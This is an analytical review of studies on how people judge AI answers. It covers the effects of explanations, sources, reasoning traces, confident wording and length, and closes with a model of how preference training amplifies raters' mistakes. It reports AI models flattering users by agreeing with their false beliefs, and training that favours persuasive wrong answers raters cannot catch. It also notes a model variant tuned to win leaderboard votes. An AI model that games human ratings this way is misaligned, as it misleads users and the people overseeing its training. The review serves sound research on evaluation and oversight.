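In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 Americans answered factual questions with help from "Theta". They were told Theta was a prototype chatbot, but the researchers had prepared its answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Each participant saw four correct and four wrong answers from Theta and got no feedback. Each set of four contained one bare answer, one with an explanation of up to 180 words, one with links to three sources, and one with both. Every question had two possible answers, and participants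 gave their own final answer, so agreeing with Theta meant approving its answer.

The researchers wanted questions that people could not answer from memory. They tested 32 on a separate group of 50 people and picked 12 that fewer than half got right. One was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about half do).

| | Agreement with correct answers (H) | Agreement with wrong answers (F) | d′ | c |
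|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without explanations or sources, d′ was negative because participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, which most people would guess wrong because the wrong answer sounds right.

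Explanations raised agreement with correct answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost 5. The 0.17 rise in d′ could easily be due to chance, since each d′ in the table is uncertain by about ±0.2. The 0.25 fall in c is probably not due to chance, so explanations mainly made people more willing to agree. Sources hardly changed c but raised d′ by 0.48. When an answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers back up from 68.2% to 76.9% and did not improve d′.

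On these questions, participants approved 83% of wrong answers and 78% of correct ones when the answers came with an explanation but no sources, so a developer who used approval as a training reward would have favored the errors. Rewarding answers that participants thought were well justified would have worked no better. On a scale from 1 to 7, adding an explanation raised the average rating for justification from 2.58 to 5.52 for correct answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. Correct answers scored higher, by about half a point, only when sources accompanied the explanation. Ordinary questions would be easier for raters to judge than these 12.

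### Contradictions

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and with 83.3% when it didn't. They agreed with 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation.

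A contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled out the explanation's persuasive effect, but more than two thirds of participants still accepted the answer. The comparison is a little uneven, because Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally in three questions, and those questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

Questioning a model does not reliably expose contradictions. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Participants then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. One reason they gave for the increased confidence was that ChatGPT had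 repeated its answer.

### Opening the sources

In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link to a source, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that had links. When participants clicked, they agreed with 82% of correct answers but still agreed with 63% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.57. When they had links but didn't click, d′ was −0.03. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain all of that difference. Participants also spent about twice as long on a question when they clicked (2.1 minutes against 1.1). The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, which raters can't always count on.

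Putting the evidence next to the answer makes the answer easier to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict in the same window, and had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also wrote an explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

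Time pressure probably influenced this. In a pilot without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim. Raters with a deadline are more like the participants in the main experiment than those in the pilot.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers that an AI had drawn from documents. Some had the full document, some had passages that a search tool had picked out, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People given the passages worked faster than those given the full document and were about as accurate. People given the explanation were also quick, but they relied on the AI too much and made more mistakes, particularly when the answers were long. A search tool picks passages by matching words, whereas the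 model that chose the quotations about the Belphins picked them to support an answer.

### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's judgments of answers they can't work out themselves. They used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the terms but usually not solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, four of which were wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

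There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most companies show their users. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterward. One group's explanations were one-sided, arguing that the answer was correct, and the other's were two-sided, with arguments for and against it.

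| | Correct answers approved (H) | Wrong answers approved (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this description of the traces. Compared with people who saw only answers, those who saw traces approved 15 points more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. Their d′ was as high as in the group that saw two-sided explanations, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly.

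The two groups differ in how readily they approved answers (c), not in how well they told correct answers from wrong ones (d′). People with traces approved more correct answers and more wrong ones than people with two-sided explanations did. Palod and colleagues have good reason to worry about those wrong answers, but a higher approval rate doesn't mean that traces carried no information. Their main measure, the share of approved answers that were wrong, was lower with every kind of explanation (41% to 44%) than with none (47%). They attribute the high figure for bare answers to the participants' limited knowledge.

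The description fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, because they raised approval of wrong answers by about 4 points. But most of the additional approvals went to correct answers.

These results, including the differences in c, are uncertain because the groups were small. Each rate comes from about 100 verdicts, so each d′ could be off by about 0.36 in either direction. The advantage of traces over bare answers is 0.41 in d′, with a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.9. The experiment would have needed about 80 people per group, instead of 25, for an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size. Half of the eight problems were also the same for everyone, so about half of all verdicts on wrong answers concerned the same two errors. If one of those errors was easy to see in the trace, it could explain much of the result.

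A messy trace may also have warned people about a wrong answer. Participants approved 87% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 36% when they said it hadn't. The published figures imply that 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful traces. Clarity was therefore a weak clue to correctness, but people relied on it heavily. It would stop being a clue if a model learned to write clear traces for its wrong answers, and a summary may already hide some of a trace's messiness.

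Participants found one-sided explanations helpful in 83% of cases, even though the model that wrote them had not solved the problem. The figures were 72% for two-sided explanations and 57% for traces. Yet when participants said they didn't know how to solve a problem, they judged only 51% of answers correctly with a one-sided explanation, about the same as guessing, compared with 57% with a two-sided explanation and 59% with a trace.

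Two-sided explanations may work for the same reason that explaining a second possibility helped Hirt and Markman's students. Both remind people that the first answer could be wrong.

### Missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted errors into explanations to find out which kinds people notice. They showed each of 800 people one image with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the image or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgments.

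| | Said there was an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

d′ measures how well people told each kind of flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. (Comparing c between rows would be misleading, since every row has the same 15.5% false-alarm rate.) By this measure, people were half as good at noticing a missing step as at noticing a contradiction. A reader can point to a contradiction in the text, but to notice a missing step, they have to work out independently what the argument needs. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention, in which case the gap they overlooked was not necessarily a mistake.

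Participants who missed the error in the model's reasoning gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for sound reasoning. Those who noticed it gave 3.30 and 1.99. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the ordinary output of six models.

People found more errors when they were likely to dislike the conclusion. When the verdict matched the scenario's answer key, 31% noticed a missing step and 55% noticed a contradiction. When it didn't match, 48% and 82% did, but 27% also reported an error in sound reasoning, compared with 4% when the verdict matched. Much of the difference came from how suspicious people were. For missing steps, d′, which measures how well people distinguished flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, was higher when the verdict matched (1.25 against 0.56), although these figures come from only about 100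 people per group. A rater who already believes a wrong answer will probably not look hard for a gap in the argument.

The six AI models had the same weakness, detecting 30% to 68% of missing steps compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. Detection of missing steps depended heavily on the instructions. When asked generally to look for errors, the model being tested found 31% of missing steps. When given a list of error types, it found 79%, while the share of sound reasoning it wrongly flagged stayed at 20%, so d′ rose from 0.35 to 1.65. When the instructions focused on omissions, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning, and d′ fell to 1.28. A list of error types might help human raters too, but Park and colleagues did not test that.

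### Long traces and short ones

People can be very good at finding an error in a short calculation. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people examples of reasoning about arithmetic, logic and factual questions, written in six formats. The examples averaged about four steps, and some contained one inserted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct examples. When the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

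More participants nonetheless chose the planned format as their overall favorite (26%, against 22% for plain steps). A plan can make reasoning look better organized without making any single step easier to check. The samples were small. The two false alarm rates match 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 verdicts, so that difference may be chance, but the gap in finding the faulty step is much larger.

Real traces are often much longer than four steps. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described them as too long, repetitive and badly structured, and had trouble following the argument when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. Some checked the opening plan, some checked the main assumptions and results, and one looked for places where the model kept repeating itself. Whether such a reader finds an error depends partly on where it is. This could explain why participants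 did so much better with four steps of arithmetic than with the traces in Palod's experiment, although the problems in Palod's experiment were also much harder.

### Length and confidence

A longer explanation can make people more confident without helping them judge the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. For some participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. The median length of one model's explanations was 115 words for the long version and 34 for the short one. In the shortest version, the model gave only its answer and said whether it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

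People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident in one with a long explanation. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by how often a person gave a correct answer a higher confidence estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence, a difference that appears not to be real. Under the usual assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25, respectively. Adding 80 to 100 words of argument had the same effect as lowering the threshold for accepting an answer.

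The models' explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be correct. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers separated correct from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time. These figures correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and a little over 0.3 for the readers.

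Wording can narrow this gap. People believed an answer less when the model said it was unsure, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matches its probability. From the estimates they had already collected, they kept only those where the two agreed. For all three models, these estimates were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A rater, however, only has to reject the wrong answer, without finding the right one.

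Confident wording does harm when a model uses it regardless of how good its explanation is. Park and colleagues presented moral reasoning in three tones. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Tone had no significant effect on how much they trusted the system or agreed with its verdict, so asking people about their trust would not have revealed the problem.

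Park and colleagues interpret this as confidence suppressing scrutiny. But their rates average 46%, and flawed reasoning alone would average 58%, so the rates appear to include sound reasoning. Confident wording may therefore have raised people's threshold for reporting any error, real or imagined. The effect did look largest for missing steps, which were already the hardest to notice.

### When an explanation informs

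Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to make them more useful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on an AI's predictions more when it explained them, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. They also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so extra time is not a sign that people are checking.

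The clearest case of explanations helping comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered questions from the US law school admission test, the LSAT, with different kinds of AI help:

| | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
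| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A lower threshold for accepting answers can't explain this result, because participants who saw the language model's explanations followed correct answers more often and wrong answers less often.

Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions, in 2021, and found that written explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so the type of question can't fully explain the newer result. Language models may now write arguments detailed enough for readers to see where they fail. But the type of question probably matters too. An LSAT question comes with a short passage that contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Kim's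 participants had nothing to check an explanation against unless they opened a link, and most of Palod's knew too little physics and chemistry to test a step even when they could see it.

The same condition helps explain which errors people catch. Most of Park's participants noticed made-up details, but they had the image in front of them. A made-up date or statistic in an answer about history would not conflict with anything on the screen, so a rater would have to know the subject or look it up. Contradictions can be found without outside knowledge, but people still have to look for them. When Park and colleagues asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of participants noticed the contradiction. When Kim and colleagues asked only for a final answer, 30% rejected the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. The materials were very different, but a rater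 who has to check the reasoning will probably catch more errors than one who only has to say whether an answer is good.

Missing information is harder to deal with, because careful reading of the explanation may not reveal it. In the Belphin example, a rater would have had to go back to the story to discover what the model left out.

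## What raters prefer when they compare AI answers

Most experiments with model-written explanations asked participants whether an answer was right. Raters whose judgments train models usually answer a broader question, such as which of two answers is more helpful. Correctness can affect their choice, but so can an answer's length, tone and layout, and whether it agrees with the user.

### Separating the features of an answer

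In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what raters reward using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or more empathetic. A regression then estimated how much each feature shifted the raters' choice when the others were equal. Using only these features, the regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate test set, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

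Features of answers often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Long answers tend to contain more lists, for example, and a model that writes long answers may also be better overall. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, addresses part of this problem by looking separately at differences between answers from the same model.

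Correctness is also harder to measure than style, because a program can count words exactly but GPT-4 can be wrong about which answer is truthful. Suppose raters pick a correct answer over an equally plausible wrong one 73% of the time, which makes a, the weight of correctness in the choice model, equal to 1. If GPT-4's labels are right only 80% of the time and the errors are random, the regression will estimate a at 0.57. If GPT-4 instead tends to label convincing errors as truthful, the estimate of a will include some of the raters' preference for plausibility.

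The other method is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the ratings change. This gives better evidence of cause and effect, but only if nothing else changes. A model told to sound more confident may also make different claims, so the experimenter has to recheck which answers are correct.

### Assertive wording and admitted uncertainty

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to change the tone of five models as they wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain tone, and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as factually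 wrong were:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers judged assertive answers wrong about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked assertive answers wrong less than a third as often as cautious ones. If the researchers' sample was typical, crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the wrong cautious answers and at most 9% of the wrong assertive ones.

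The percentages come from only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the difference in true error rates between cautious and assertive answers could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither of these points explains why crowdworkers missed so many of the errors in assertive answers.

A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings more than any other fault, so refusals probably account for some of the low ratings of cautious answers.

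Newer analyses also find that raters favor confidence, though not strongly. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It calculates each trait's "strength" by combining how often the two answers differ in that trait with how well that difference predicts the vote. Confident statements scored 0.10 and admitting uncertainty scored −0.05.

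Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. An answer lost about 2 points for each standard deviation of additional wording typical of refusals or disclaimers, which is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt. The ratings date from late 2023, when people had less experience with chatbots.

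Even a small penalty for expressing uncertainty could be harmful. Steyvers and colleagues found that people can judge answers better when a model's wording matches its actual confidence. A rater who marks down every answer that expresses doubt discourages wording that would help other people notice errors.

### Agreement with the user

In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's stated or implied beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects.

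A preference for agreement isn't necessarily a mistake, because the user may be right. To allow for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader label the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and score how far each answer agreed with them. In tests, the grader's labels matched people's about 92% of the time. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. In percentage points, the gaps were:

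| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters reward flattery in general, because much of the preference appears where agreement is appropriate.

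Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is an important exception. Voters there wrote the questions, so an answer that endorses a bad moral claim may be endorsing the voter's own view. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only asked to imagine that they had written the requests. This may explain the difference, but the datasets also contain different questions and models. The gaps are not adjusted for other features of the answers, so a more agreeable answer may have won because it was also longer or better written.

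### Length and formatting

Length has the best-documented effect on votes, because public leaderboards try to correct for it. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that ran the site added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

To measure the style difference in length, the method subtracts one answer's token count from the other's, divides by their sum, and rescales the result so that different features can be compared. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the weight of the style feature, γ, at the same time.

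In LMSYS's regression of which answers raters preferred, the weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, one additional unit of length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one additional unit of lists raises it to only 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

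The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The corrected ranking is not necessarily more accurate. As LMSYS points out, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and correcting for length then removes some credit the model deserved. The correction also does not address convincing errors in answers of ordinary length.

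The effect of length had barely changed by April 2025, when *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added tone and emojis to the regression. Length had a weight of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was one of the models that dropped after this correction. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference".

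Length also mattered in PRISM, where each standard deviation of additional length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 1.9 points for lists and headings. But the median answer had only 57 words, so longer answers may have contained more of what the person wanted to know. Hosking's crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

Other data show weaker effects. In the preference data analyzed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, but most pairs were similar in length, so raters had little opportunity to show a preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether people liked an answer more when it was formatted with markdown (headings, lists and bold text). Two people judged 30 pairs each and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, which is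 too close to half to establish a preference with so few judgments.

The effect of style can also vary by task. Arena stopped correcting its search leaderboard for style by default in August 2025 because the effects there differed from those in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 it began correcting for two other biases in one type of comparison, where it had found that voters favored the answer on the left and also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

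None of these corrections measures whether an answer is right. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that does, by combining votes with labels for more than 2 million factual claims. The labels have a weight of 25% by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that visitors see this ranking only if they select it.

### How much correctness counts

In the Chatbot Arena votes analyzed in *Feedback Forensics*, factual correctness had a strength of 0.11, below structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). A trait's strength is low if the two answers seldom differ in it, and two answers to the same question may differ in layout much more often than in accuracy. These figures therefore don't prove that voters care more about formatting than about facts.

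Many rated conversations also contain few factual claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations, most of them about recommendations, feelings or general questions. Only 12 of the answers made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes, and another dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

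People care about correctness when they know which answers are correct. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot had been right and then rated how willing they were to use it again. The average rating was 3.58 after a correct answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. Neither the topic nor the type of reliability indicator shown beside the answer made a significant difference. So if raters give correctness little weight, the main reason is probably that they can't detect it.

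Seeing the evidence helps raters detect which answer is more correct. In a test reported in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared two answers and could see the material the answers should be based on. They had no preference in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%. If the answers were equally plausible on average, this implies that *a* is about 0.9, well above LMSYS's 0.249 for a unit of length. But the two figures come from different people doing different tasks, so we can't use them to tell how the same rater would weigh correctness against length.

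### Experts, time and written criteria

In Hosking's study, the researchers marked factual errors in about five times as many ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did, and in eleven times as many assertive ones. This may be because the researchers knew what the experiment was about and checked carefully, rather than because they had more expertise. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking two answers for several kinds of error, and their median pay of more than £13 an hour suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. None of these studies changed only the time available, so they can't show how much of the gap extra time would close.

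Few studies directly compare experts with other raters. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts reviewed 100 votes by users of AI search tools and agreed with 68% of them, excluding ties. Chance agreement would be 50%. Some of the disagreement may reflect taste, since the experts were not determining which answer was correct.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between people who know a field and people who judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. The second group knows exactly what a good answer needs, which should make them rely less on surface features. But raters without matched expertise gave an overall preference, while both expert groups judged the answers on separate criteria. Any difference between the non-expert and expert ratings could therefore come from the rating method rather than from expertise.

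Raters can look past length when they can follow the argument. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two annotators compared mathematical proofs written by AI models. They sometimes independently chose the same proof even when surface features such as length favored the other, which suggests that they were reading the proofs. As with an LSAT question, everything needed to check a proof should be on the page.

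Written criteria change what raters reward, but only for errors the raters notice. Hosking and colleagues compared quality ratings from people who had first gone through a list of possible errors with ratings from people who had not. The first group's ratings were more closely related to almost every type of error, but that group also overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

Even when raters score each criterion separately, one judgment can affect another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and contradictions in it, although neither should depend on the prompt. Their poor overall impression of the answer seems to have affected how they judged its details. A good impression might similarly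 make errors harder to notice.

Telling raters to value accuracy may not help much, because most already say they do. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average. Chen and colleagues found that people who prioritized a quality more highly favored models that other participants saw as strong in it, but did not give more credit for the measurable text features meant to represent it.

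### Whether plausibility counts for more on harder questions

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues provides the closest evidence on difficulty. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to a user who believed each one. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued that the user was right. To make the false replies convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers compared each pair and were not allowed to look anything up. Because they did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves, the experiment tested whether the false argument persuaded them rather than flattered them.

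Crowdworkers usually preferred the correct reply to a well-argued false one, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, preferring the false reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correct reply was only a short remark with no explanation, such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model preferred the false one 95% of the time across all misconceptions.

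The measure of difficulty is a weak point. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 thought they were to be true. The easiest group includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest includes the claim that we are living through an epidemic of sleep loss, which is more open to debate. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. If these are more common in the harder groups, the crowdworkers were right in some of the cases counted as mistakes.

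Even with perfect labels, the result would have several possible explanations. In the choice model, raters prefer the wrong answer with probability σ(b × g − a), where a reflects how well they detect errors, b is the weight they give to plausibility, and g is how much more plausible the wrong answer is. On harder questions, raters might be worse at detecting errors, which lowers a, or they might rely more on how convincing an answer sounds, which raises b. Or the false claims might be easier to argue for, which raises g without any change in how raters judge.

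To separate these, an experimenter would have to vary plausibility at each level of difficulty. The following invented numbers show why:

| | a | b | Wrong answer preferred when equally plausible | Wrong answer preferred when 2 units more plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |
| Hard question, errors harder to detect | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| Hard question, plausibility more persuasive | 2 | 1 | 12% | 50% |

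In both hard cases, b has doubled relative to a, and raters choose a more plausible wrong answer half the time. Only the comparison between equally plausible answers shows which weight has changed. If a has fallen, raters need better ways to detect errors, such as sources or expert help. If b has risen, it would also help to remove confident wording and other features that persuade without providing evidence.

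None of the preference-data studies described here makes this comparison. In the advice experiments, people relied more on an algorithm's advice as a task became harder, which suggests that b may rise. But they may have relied on it more because they knew less themselves, which would also lower a.

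## What training does with the raters' mistakes

When 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, training can make the model give that answer far more than 60% of the time.

As before, τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose training shifts a little probability toward one answer. The shift gains that answer's reward, r, and costs τ × ln(new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the best solution no further shift helps, so gain minus cost must be equal for all answers. Solving for the new probability gives:

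new probability = starting probability × e^(r/τ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model's answers are either correct or wrong and either plausible or plain. The reward is correctness + 1.5 × plausibility, where each is 1 or 0, and τ is 0.5. With invented starting shares, training has this effect:

| | Reward | e^(r/τ) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
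| Correct and plausible | 2.5 | 148 | 20% | 86.5% |
| Correct but plain | 1 | 7.4 | 30% | 6.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 1.5 | 20 | 10% | 5.9% |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 1 | 40% | 1.2% |

Training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 93%, but it also raises the plausible share of the remaining errors from 20% to 83%. If a rater approves 70% of plausible errors and 30% of plain ones, the false approval rate (F) rises from 38% to 63%. The rater still approves fewer errors in total because so few remain. Wrong answers that the rater approves fall from 19% of all answers to 4%. Someone who uses the model is better off on average, but is much less likely to notice when it is wrong.

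Giving correctness more weight would not change the mix of errors, because every wrong answer scores 0 for correctness and only plausibility distinguishes one error from another. Training multiplies the odds that an error is plausible by e^(1.5/0.5), or about 20. A stronger penalty (a higher τ) reduces this effect, but it also reduces the gain in accuracy. With τ at 1, 79% of answers end up correct and 53% of errors are plausible. With τ at 0.25, both figures are 99%.

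Accuracy rises in this example partly because the model could already write answers that were both correct and plausible. Suppose instead that the truth is hard to argue for, so all the correct answers are plain and half of the wrong ones are plausible. The same training then lowers the share of correct answers from 50% to 41%.

### When a rater's bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. (Their β is 1/τ.) Their result holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks:

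change in the trait's share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers that have the trait before training. M₁ is the average of e^(r/τ) among those answers, and M₀ is the average among the rest. The trait becomes more common whenever M₁ is larger than M₀.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief. Training then changes little, unless the difference in reward is very large. A model that reliably gives the correct answer despite the false belief is therefore partly protected from its raters' biases.

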